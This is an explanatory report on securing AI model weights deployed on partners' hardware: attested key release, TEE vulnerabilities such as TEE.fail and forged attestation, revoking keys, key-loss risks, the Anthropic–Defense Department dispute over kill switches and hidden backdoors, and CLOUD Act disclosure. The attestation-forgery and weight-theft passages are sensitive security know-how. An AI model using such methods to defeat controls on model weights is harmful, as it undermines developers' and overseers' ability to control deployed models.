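The largest models need many accelerators. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model would fill at least 25 of them, and they would exchange data constantly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these links out of their 2025 paper. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, announced in October 2026 that it intends to extend NVIDIA's protection across processors, accelerators and the NVLink connections between them. It plans to start with selected servers that use NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, which it expects to offer before the end of the year. A developer whose model fits on one accelerator can therefore choose from more established hardware than one whose model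 needs 25.

How much encryption slows the model should depend on the same links. If a server can encrypt ten gigabytes a second on the way to its accelerators, sending a 2 TB model would take 200 seconds, but only when the server starts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so encrypting it should add almost nothing to the response time. When a model is split across many accelerators, however, they exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow encryption on those connections would delay every answer. It is therefore worth asking a hardware supplier how fast the protected links are.

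### What companies offer

The large cloud providers already sell the main parts. AWS has Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines that no one can log in to, and NitroTPM, which provides the server measurements described earlier. Google has Confidential Space, and Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines with Secure Key Release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some cloud key management services can check attestation evidence as part of a key's policy, but the cloud provider then both supplies the hardware evidence and runs the service that checks it.

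Smaller companies aim their products more directly at partner-held weights. In March, Corvex (2026), which runs AI infrastructure, announced early availability of a service called Secure Model Weights. The developer checks the host's hardware and software before releasing a key, and the weights are readable only inside the accelerator. This resembles the cleanest of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's designs. Corvex uses Intel TDX on the main processor and NVIDIA's protection on the accelerator, and it protects the key transfer with a method designed to resist future quantum computers. CoreWeave's October announcement included a service that lets customers keep their wrapping keys in their own systems, and attestation that a key system can require before releasing anything. CoreWeave also stresses that it does not develop competing models, unlike the three largest cloud providers.

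In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software in TEEs, proposed a common standard for such arrangements, called Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the developer signs a set of conditions, and its weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the new standard "protects the model from the customer," whereas existing products do the reverse.

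The check follows the same pattern as NVIDIA's. The protected software requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Evidence from the processor, and from the accelerator if the conditions require it, ties that challenge to a measurement of the software and to a temporary key for the transfer. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked and the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the data key for that one launch. Zhu and colleagues' file format also puts a signed access policy alongside encrypted weights, but relies on a trusted key server to enforce it. OPAQUE's proposal adds a way for the key server to check the machine.

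OPAQUE released the standard as a developer preview, so it is still early to judge it. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which suggests that reproducible builds are practical for this kind of program.

The publicly available demo and tests are more limited. According to Help Net Security, the introductory demo runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that accompany the standard also use artificial certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. Passing all 91 shows that the program follows its own rules, but a developer would still have to test the machines it planned to put its weights on.

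Of the arrangements in the previous section, Apple's use of Google's cloud comes closest to attested release in practice. Apple's devices send requests only to machines that prove they are running Apple's software, but Apple has not said whether the key to its stored weights depends on the same proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design, not how Anthropic's partners run Claude. The signed measurements from AWS's Mantle engine give a developer little control over its weights if AWS also holds the key and decides which measurements to accept.

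### The partner owns the building

NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against physical attacks or side channels. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as a program's timing or pattern of memory use, that reveals something about the data the program handles. These are large exclusions for a model in a partner's data centre, because the partner controls the host and decides who may open the machines.

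An attacker can observe some side channels without touching the hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a study of the same name, in which researchers used software on the host to trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine was using. AMD considers all the techniques in the study already known and outside what its own TEE is designed to prevent. Such traces probably reveal little about the weights, since a program tends to read them in much the same order whatever their values. The software that handles the data key needs more care, because the key is short and even small leaks could help an attacker reconstruct it.

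Physical attacks are the greater danger. In three studies published in 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap used about $1,000 of equipment to read the encrypted data as it passed, and Battering RAM used less than $50 of parts to interfere with the data, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 in a study called TEE.fail.

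In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a set-up for observing a TEE's encrypted memory for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They exploited a weakness in the TEEs of current server processors, which always encrypt the same data in the same memory location to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chip makers accepted this weakness when they raised the amount of memory a TEE could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB.

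The researchers used it on a fully updated Intel machine to extract the key that underlies attestation. With that key they could sign false evidence for computers that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran accelerator workloads outside any TEE while appearing to satisfy NVIDIA's check. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

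Their targets included blockchain services and tools for hosting programs, and they did not try to steal a developer's encrypted weights. But a partner that had extracted one attestation key could start an ordinary, unprotected machine and sign a statement that it was running the approved software in a TEE. The nonce would not prevent this, because the partner could sign a fresh statement for each challenge. The developer's verifier would accept the statement, the KMS would release the data key, and the partner could decrypt every file that the key protects. As Help Net Security notes in its article on OPAQUE's standard, a valid signature does not show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

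The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which a visiting technician would struggle to get but a partner that runs its own machines already has.

The chip makers do not regard vulnerability to these physical attacks as a fault in their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of SGX and TDX protection, and confirms that the new study covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. The security researcher Bruce Schneier rejects this defence in his post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

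Intel and AMD may be right about what they promised, since their documents set these limits before the attacks appeared, but Schneier is closer to the truth about what their customers are buying. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator to guard the hardware, yet many people use them to avoid trusting the operator, as a developer does when it wants to keep its weights from a partner. Corvex says that protection in its own service is "no longer a policy choice; it's a certainty", but the service relies on Intel TDX, one of the technologies that the researchers broke, so the claim is hard to accept.

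There is no complete fix for current processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it cannot change how these chips encrypt memory through a software update, so the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Responding to the earlier studies, Intel pointed to an optional mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 that detects some tampering with memory. This mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter how memory behaves. It does not stop an attacker who only reads the encrypted data, and TEE.fail worked on fifth-generation machines.

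Some blockchain services have begun to check that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre, or to accept only individual processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Apple's ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in its system could support a similar check. With either defence, an outsider who bought a second-hand server and extracted its attestation key at home could no longer use that key to request the weights.

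Neither defence does much against a dishonest partner, because its processors are on the list and its data centre is the approved location. A developer would have to limit physical access as well. It could ask the partner to keep the machines in a locked room, let staff enter only in pairs or with an outside witness, and use seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. These measures would make it harder for one bribed technician to attach a device unnoticed. A partner that decided as a company to take the weights could still get around them, since it employs the guards and holds the keys to the room.

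## Does withdrawing the key stop a deployed model?

Disabling a wrapping key prevents servers from loading a model, but it does not stop servers already running it, because they hold the decrypted weights in memory and no longer need the key. A developer that wants a partner to stop at once has to control the servers or the requests that reach them. Otherwise it needs software that runs only while its permission is regularly renewed.

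### What keeps working

If a developer disables the wrapping key in its KMS, the effect on each copy of the model depends on whether that copy still needs the key.

| Copy of the weights | What happens after noon |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file whose data key nobody has kept | No one can open it until the developer enables the key again |
| Encrypted file whose data key a cloud service has cached | The service can open it until the cache expires |
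| Weights in the memory of a running server | The server continues to answer requests until it restarts |
| Backup encrypted under a different wrapping key | Anyone with access to that key can open it |
| Readable copy that someone saved earlier | Nothing changes |

AWS describes cached keys as a brief exception, but adds that they work until the customer deactivates the resource or the cache expires. For an encrypted disk attached to a rented server, the key could keep working for as long as the disk stays attached. If the weights are on such a disk, the program that runs the model could crash, restart and reload them without a new request to the KMS. The developer would have to wait for the whole machine to restart or for someone to detach the disk before the withdrawal took effect.

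Destroying the wrapping key makes the loss in the first row permanent but has no effect on the last three rows. The weights can also be copied without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider's administration interfaces can duplicate a service as well as shut it down. If the duplicate included the contents of a server's memory, it would include the readable weights.

### How long the servers last

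Suppose the developer withdraws the key while 1,000 servers are running the model, each with a one-in-seven chance of restarting on any given day. A server that restarts requests the data key, is refused and stops serving. After t days, the expected number still serving is 1,000 × (6/7)^t, which is about 857 after one day, 340 after seven, 116 after fourteen and 10 after thirty. Half the servers are gone after four and a half days, but the expected number does not fall below one until day 45. The partner gets between 6,000 and 7,000 server-days of use from the model after the withdrawal.

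Real servers do not restart independently. A software update could restart all 1,000 in one night, while hardly any might restart in a quiet month. The estimate also assumes that the partner does not change its behavior. A partner that wanted to keep the model would postpone restarts, or save a readable copy to disk first, and the withdrawal might then never take effect.

### Permission that expires

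The developer can shorten the delay by making permission temporary. The software that runs the model then has to renew its permission through the developer's KMS at regular intervals. If a renewal doesn't arrive in time, the software stops answering requests and erases the weights and the data key from memory. If each permission lasts 24 hours, none of the 1,000 servers should still be running the model a day after the developer stops renewing permissions.

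This works only if the partner cannot alter the software. On an ordinary server, an administrator could delete the check or copy the weights before the deadline. Attested key release makes this harder, because a program without the check would not receive the data key. A partner that extracted the hardware's attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could get around this protection. The software also needs a clock that the partner cannot slow down.

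AWS suggests importing a wrapping key with a short lifetime, but this is a weaker form of temporary permission because the key's expiry stops only new loads of the model.

Short-lived permissions make the service depend more on the KMS. A server can survive a KMS outage if it requests renewal well before its permission expires and keeps retrying.

| Permission lasts | Server asks for renewal | Longest it runs after withdrawal | KMS outage it can survive | Requests a second from 1,000 servers |
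|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 24 hours | About 12 hours | 0.02 |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | About 23 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | About 50 minutes | 1.7 |

Frequent renewal adds little load, because the number of requests is a tiny fraction of the 1,800 a second that AWS allows an external key store by default. The developer mainly has to choose how long a withdrawn model may keep running, since a KMS failure of about the same length will shut down the whole service. For an ordinary commercial model, a day seems reasonable. An hour might suit a model that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, if the developer can keep its KMS running reliably enough.

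### Outages and lost keys

A developer that holds its own key can cut itself off by accident. With an external key store, it can disconnect AWS from its key manager on demand, which makes every key in the store unusable until the developer reconnects them. A power cut at the key manager has much the same effect. AWS makes the customer responsible for keeping the key manager available and the key safe.

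Small mistakes can also cause an outage. AWS signs its requests to the customer's proxy with a credential that the customer must replace periodically. AWS recommends a proxy that accepts two credentials at once, so the old one still works during the switch. A developer whose proxy accepts only one could block its own servers during a routine replacement.

If permissions don't expire, servers already running the model can keep running it when the key manager fails. If one in seven servers restarts each day, an hour-long outage would keep about six of the 1,000 servers from coming back, and a day-long outage would keep out 143. This gives the developer time to repair the key manager, but the same delay slows its attempts to withdraw a model.

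Losing the key is worse than withdrawing it, because AWS warns that files encrypted under a lost or deleted external key are unrecoverable. The running servers might then hold the only readable weights. A developer that can log in to one of them could copy the weights out and encrypt them under a new key, and with 1,000 servers it would probably have weeks to do so. If the servers run in TEEs without a function for exporting weights, nobody can recover the weights. Adding that function would mean restarting the server, which requires the lost key.

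Developers have three main ways to guard against this, and each gives someone more power over the key.

The first is redundancy. AWS allows several key managers that share the same keys, such as a cluster of HSMs, to serve one external key store. If one key manager is down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, two that fail independently are both down for less than an hour a year. But an intruder then has two places to attack, and an administrator who deletes a key from a cluster may delete it everywhere, so the developer also needs an offline backup. The backup has to restore exactly the same key, because AWS does not let a customer link an existing KMS key to a different external key.

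In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the key and hands it over under agreed conditions. A partner might ask for this in case the developer goes bankrupt. The escrow agent could decrypt the stored weights if it also obtained the encrypted files. The release conditions can also undo the developer's power to withdraw the key. If the partner may claim the key whenever the developer "fails to provide access", it could treat a deliberate withdrawal as such a failure. A copy of the external key for an AWS external key store is less dangerous but less useful, because AWS must also remove its own layer of encryption.

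Split control divides the key among several people so that a minimum number must cooperate to restore it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. If two people should be enough, the developer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's numerical value and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can then work out the line and recover the key, but one person can't, because a single point is compatible with every possible key. To require three people, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

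To calculate the effect of these choices, suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing what they hold and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key in a year | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | Less than one in three million | 23% |
| Two pieces, both needed | 10% | 0.25% |
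| Five pieces, all needed | 23% | Less than one in three million |
| Five pieces, any three enough | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring three pieces out of five gives good protection against both dangers. The double encryption in AWS's external key store resembles the arrangement with two pieces, since a loss on either side makes the data unrecoverable. In practice the risks are not independent, because five employees in one office could lose their pieces in the same fire.

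Split control also has drawbacks. Any three of the five holders can together open the weights, or block a restoration by refusing to take part. The whole key is also exposed on the machine that combines the pieces. Because gathering the holders takes time, the method suits a backup key better than one that servers need every time they start.

### Who can cut off whom?

Whoever runs the machines can stop a model within minutes by switching them off, with or without the key. A cloud provider can therefore cut off both the developer and the partner. A developer whose model runs on a partner's machines can cut the partner off slowly if it controls the key, but may have no way to do so if it doesn't control the key.

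In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued about this in court. The department had been using special Claude models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

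The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the technical dispute. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and warned of hidden backdoors. In a court filing, the government repeated the claim about disabling Claude, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

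Anthropic replied that it could do nothing of the kind. In a sworn declaration, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described a company that hands over a model and then has no way to reach it. The court recorded these points as undisputed:

- Anthropic's role is limited to providing the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
- Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, and cannot see the department's prompts.
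- The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. A newly trained model has to replace it, after testing and approval by the department.
- The restrictions on use are purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as writing that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". In a second case in Washington, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged a separate designation under another law. Axios (2026) reported that the company also told the appeals court that it has no visibility into its deployed models and cannot control them.

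Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government had every reason to produce contrary evidence and did not. In its August ruling, the district court in California found that the government had in effect conceded the point about deployed models, and it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims.

The court did not mention encryption keys in its account of the deployment. But if the servers had needed Anthropic's permission to load Claude, the company could have shut the model down gradually by refusing permission. Anthropic's statement that it cannot shut the model down therefore suggests that it holds no key the servers need, and that the department or its contractors can load the weights without its permission. This inference applies only to these government systems.

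By the time of the ruling, the government was relying on a different fear, that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Custody of the key would not prevent this, because the developer creates the weights. The department can test a new model before deciding whether to deploy it, although tests might miss a well-hidden change. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington sided with the government by two votes to one, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". This seems to refer to changes in the model itself, so it does not contradict the evidence that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed copy.

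The government could cut off its own access quickly. After President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and Department of Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks. The Defense Department gave its units 180 days to remove the products. After deployment, Anthropic could exert influence only by refusing to supply a successor, which would have left the department with a model that worked as before but grew outdated.

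### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Access to Anthropic's commercial models can end much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 through its own service, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its more restricted relative, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. By the next day it had shut off access for everyone, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

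Anthropic's statement covers access to the models but not weights, keys or the partners' copies. The company that had to cut off access probably differed by platform. Where Anthropic ran the model itself, as in Claude Platform on AWS, it could stop answering requests. Fable 5 was also available on Bedrock, according to AI Radar, an online digest of AWS announcements. AWS runs Bedrock's models in accounts that model developers cannot enter, so AWS presumably had to switch Fable 5 off there, perhaps at Anthropic's request.

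The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Bedrock, Foundry and the coding tool GitHub Copilot lost the model at once and that running sessions began to fail. If this secondary account is right, withdrawing a key probably wasn't the cause. Servers that already held the weights would have kept working unless their software had to renew its permission very often. Blocking requests for the two models or stopping the servers would better explain the sudden failures.

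The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The partners could have restored access this quickly even if they had deleted the weights, because receiving them again would not have taken much longer than restarting a stored copy. Neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have said whether anyone deleted weights or disabled a key during the 18-day suspension.

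## What can governments compel, and from whom?

A government that wants a company's data usually orders someone who has it to hand it over. For model weights, that could be the developer, the cloud provider, a serving partner, or a company that manages keys for one of them. An order achieves little if the recipient has only encrypted files, so whom a government has to approach depends partly on who holds the wrapping key.

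### The reach of the CLOUD Act

European debates about cloud keys tend to center on an American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US investigators in a drugs case had a warrant for the emails under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court held that the 1986 law did not reach data stored abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's white paper on the CLOUD Act, *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), many other US courts disagreed, but some providers began to refuse warrants for data on foreign servers.

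The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law in March 2018. The Court then found that this had made the case moot, so it never ruled on the older wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

The relevant change, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to meet their existing duties to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records. These duties cover whatever is in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, stresses that this test replaces one based on where the data is stored.

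The U.S. Department of Justice takes its explanation of control from the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties. Under that explanation, a company controls data held elsewhere if it can freely have that data produced from within the country giving the order. An American provider that can fetch a file from Frankfurt by typing a command in Seattle therefore controls the file, even if it doesn't own it. Whether the provider also controls data held by a foreign subsidiary depends on the facts of their relationship.

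The Act extended existing types of orders to data abroad without creating a general right to anyone's data. To get the contents of an account, investigators must still show a judge probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a specific crime, and the court must have jurisdiction over the provider. The Act also lets friendly governments make agreements with Washington that allow their investigators to send orders directly to American providers, but those orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

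The Act would therefore be a poor tool for an agency that only wanted a copy of a good model. A warrant is easier to imagine when the weights are themselves evidence, for example if investigators suspected an engineer of stealing a model and uploading it to a rented account. The Justice Department also denies using the Stored Communications Act to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones. This is the department's own claim about its conduct, but the probable cause requirement gives it some legal support.

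### Are model weights covered?

No US court appears to have publicly decided whether the Stored Communications Act covers model weights. Congress wrote the Act in 1986 with email and outsourced data processing in mind, and a judge would have to apply that wording to a saved copy of a model's weights.

The main provision is section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. For a remote computing service, which offers computer storage or processing to the public, it covers communications that the service holds for a customer. The customer must have sent them electronically, or they must be "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. They are covered only if the provider holds them solely to store or process them for the customer and does not have permission to access them for any other service. Section 2510 of the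 same title defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of "data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire or radio.

| What the law requires | Why a checkpoint might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| An electronic communication | Uploading a checkpoint transfers data over a network | A developer that moves a file into its own storage is not communicating with anyone |
| Material the customer sent, or the result of processing it | Training turns the developer's uploaded data and code into weights | The rented servers may have collected the training data from the web themselves |
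| Held solely to store or process it for the customer | This describes a storage bucket or a rented server | A provider that sells access to the model also holds the weights for its own business |
| A service offered to the public | The large clouds are open to anyone who pays | A data centre built for one developer may not count |

For a developer that rents ordinary storage, the arguments for coverage seem stronger. The U.S. Department of Justice lists cloud storage services among the companies the law covers. A court that excluded checkpoints because they are not messages would have trouble explaining why the law covers spreadsheets or design files. If the developer trained the model on the provider's machines and never uploaded a finished checkpoint, the law's phrase about computer processing mostly covers that case.

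Coverage is more doubtful when the provider runs the model as its own service. On Bedrock, for example, the developer looks more like a supplier than a subscriber, and AWS clearly does more with the weights than store them for the developer.

If the Stored Communications Act does not cover the weights, prosecutors could still obtain them, and might do so more easily. The Act restricts the government as well as helping it, because it specifies which kind of order investigators need for each kind of data. Without it, a grand jury could demand the weights from the serving partner with an ordinary subpoena, which requires no probable cause. US courts have long expected subpoena recipients to produce what they control, wherever they keep it. A grand jury can use the same kind of subpoena to obtain the developer's own copy, which the developer does not hold on behalf of any customer.

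Investigators can obtain records about a customer more easily than the contents of its files. Under section 2703, a court can order a provider to disclose the records if investigators offer specific facts showing that they are relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. A key's policy and the log of its use probably count as records. Investigators could therefore find out who can decrypt a developer's weights before they had enough evidence to demand the weights.

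### Who could produce readable weights?

The cloud provider has the stored files in every arrangement below. What it could do with them depends on the key.

| Arrangement | What the cloud provider could produce | Whom else a government could order |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Readable weights | The developer |
| Customer-managed key | Encrypted files, or readable weights if it can use the key without the developer | The developer |
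| BYOK | The same, until it erases its copy of the key | The developer |
| HYOK | Encrypted files, plus any data key or readable weights it has kept | The developer, or a company that runs its key manager |
| Attested key release, with the KMS outside the provider | Encrypted files, unless it can defeat the hardware protection | The developer, or whoever sets the release policy |

Cases involving customer-managed keys are the hardest to predict. A provider could argue that it has no control over readable weights, because the customer writes the policy and the key never leaves the HSM. A prosecutor could answer that the provider's storage service decrypts the same files every time the customer's servers request them. The argument would depend on whether the provider can bypass the policy, a technical point that Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise.

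With HYOK, a provider that has kept nothing can truthfully say it cannot read the stored files. But investigators could ask the provider for readable weights as the weights pass through its storage service. The provider also physically possesses the copies in the memory of running servers, though AWS would presumably respond that its Nitro servers give it no way to read them.

The CLOUD Act does not settle whether a court could make the provider create a means of access by rewriting a key policy or installing altered software. The U.S. Department of Justice calls the Act "encryption neutral" because it gives investigators no new power to make providers decrypt anything, but doesn't stop providers from helping with decryption or other laws from requiring it.

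The government would most likely rely on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders to help carry out their other orders. In 2016 the FBI used it to seek special software from Apple to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI withdrew the request after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. In a separate case, a judge in New York rejected a similar request. If the government won such a case, attested key release would be vulnerable too, since prosecutors could ask a chip maker to vouch for an unprotected machine.

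In practice, an investigator would often contact the developer first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) tells prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself if that is practical and will not compromise the investigation. One reason is that the provider may be unable to read data that its customer encrypted before uploading. The exceptions include companies devoted mainly to crime, companies likely to destroy evidence, and cases where investigators can't find a trustworthy person to approach. An established AI developer with a legal department would rarely fit these exceptions unless its management was under suspicion. This advice is for prosecutors in criminal cases and doesn't bind intelligence agencies.

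The same guidance suggests asking the provider to preserve data before anyone contacts the company. Under section 2703 of the U.S. Code, a provider must then keep the evidence it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators renew the request. No judge has to approve the request. A developer that deleted its weights in the meantime would unknowingly leave a copy with the provider. Destroying an external wrapping key would make that copy useless, but a developer that did so to frustrate an investigation would risk prosecution for obstruction.

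A developer may not learn of an order to its provider until long afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice says providers may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it, and that department policy generally limits such bans to a year. The developer might learn of the order sooner from the log of an external key manager, unless the provider hands over a data key it has already cached. With Google's Key Access Justifications, the key manager can refuse requests labelled as legal demands.

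### How can a provider or developer object?

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order if the material is unusually voluminous or producing it would be an undue burden. A 2 TB model is large compared with the results of an email search, but it fits on one disk, so the court would probably refuse.

The CLOUD Act added an objection based on foreign law, which the provider has 14 days to raise. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and lives outside the United States, and that disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. Only governments that have an agreement with the United States under the Act can qualify, as Britain and Australia do. The judge then weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider would face, and whether investigators could get the material in a less harmful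 way.

A developer in a country without an agreement cannot benefit from this procedure. Its provider can still raise the conflict of laws, and the Justice Department expects courts to balance the two countries' interests under older principles. Section 2703 lets the provider object on certain grounds, but the provider may have little reason to spend money defending a customer's model. A developer might want its contract to require the provider to contest an order and to notify the developer as soon as the law allows.

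### When the developer and the provider answer to different governments

An external key gives an American developer little protection from an American court, because the court can order the developer to decrypt the weights or supply the key. A person can sometimes refuse to reveal a password by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, but US companies don't have that right. The developer could object that the demand is too broad or irrelevant to the case. It could also ask for a protective order limiting who may handle the weights, which a judge would have good reason to grant because the weights are a valuable trade secret.

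Suppose instead that a French developer stores encrypted weights with an American provider and keeps the wrapping key in Paris. If an American court orders the provider to produce the files, investigators get 2 TB of ciphertext. To read it, they need the developer's cooperation, an American court with jurisdiction over the developer, or help from the French authorities. According to the Justice Department's white paper, the more a foreign company directs its business at the United States, the more likely an American court is to find that it has jurisdiction over the company. A French developer that sells its model to American customers might therefore receive an order directly.

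American developers have the same problem in reverse when they put copies of their models in data centres abroad. The local government can order the local operator to hand over the files, or send police to take the machines. Keeping the encryption key in the United States would protect only the stored files.

A government's ability to obtain a key also depends on which company runs the key manager. If the French company Thales manages a customer's key, a French court can obtain it more easily than an American court can, even if the HSM is in Virginia. A government could also serve an order on anyone who holds an escrow copy or enough pieces of a divided key. A developer can make those pieces harder for one government to collect by spreading them across countries, but this doesn't help if the developer's own government can order it to gather them.

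### Three cases about other data

No public case seems to involve a government compelling a cloud provider to hand over model weights, so the nearest evidence comes from disputes about other kinds of data.

#### Microsoft before the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, two Microsoft France executives appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, as scheduled in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that senators asked whether Microsoft could guarantee that data from UGAP, the body that buys services for French schools and town halls, would never go to the US government without French consent. Anton Carniaux, the company's head of legal affairs in France, answered under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee", as translated in All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*.

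The answer follows directly from section 2713, though critics treated it as a confession. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, Carniaux said that Microsoft has to obey a valid US order, and that none had so far affected a European company or public body. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told another parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, also under oath, that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). A French developer can conclude that such orders are rare but that Microsoft cannot rule them out.

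#### The BitLocker keys

In January 2026, Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. A recovery key can unlock the disk, and many users back theirs up to Microsoft's cloud. The FBI already had the laptops from an investigation of alleged unemployment fraud in Guam, and served a warrant for the keys in early 2025. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes this as the first known case of its kind.

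Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests a year for BitLocker keys, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. It hands over a key if it has one and the order is valid, but often it can't because the user never stored the key with Microsoft. Without the keys, investigators might not have been able to unlock the devices. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a court document in which a forensic expert at another US agency, ICE, said the agency had no tools for breaking into BitLocker devices.

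The laptop owners were in a similar position to a developer that uses BYOK, because their data was encrypted but the provider had a copy of the key. The case also shows that investigators can obtain the encrypted data and the key from different places. A government that had seized a disk of encrypted weights from one company could order another to hand over the key.

De Bilbao also told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys. She was explaining that the company gives authorities no general access to customers' data, and may have been thinking of business customers' keys in Azure. Taken literally, though, her statement conflicts with what Microsoft confirmed about the case in January. A developer worried about legal orders should find out whether the provider has a copy of its key, and give less weight to assurances about what the provider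 would do with it.

#### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government has tried to gain access where the provider has no key. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's devices. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make this data accessible. Later that month Apple withdrew the setting from new British users, saying it had never built a back door and never would. It also challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users' data.

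The reported orders were technical capability notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A notice can require a telecommunications operator, a term that includes many cloud services, to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, including the ability to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. A minister issues the notice, a judicial commissioner approves it, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission. The government still needs a separate warrant to obtain particular data. A 2024 amendment lets ministers require some companies to tell the government in advance about changes that could reduce its access.

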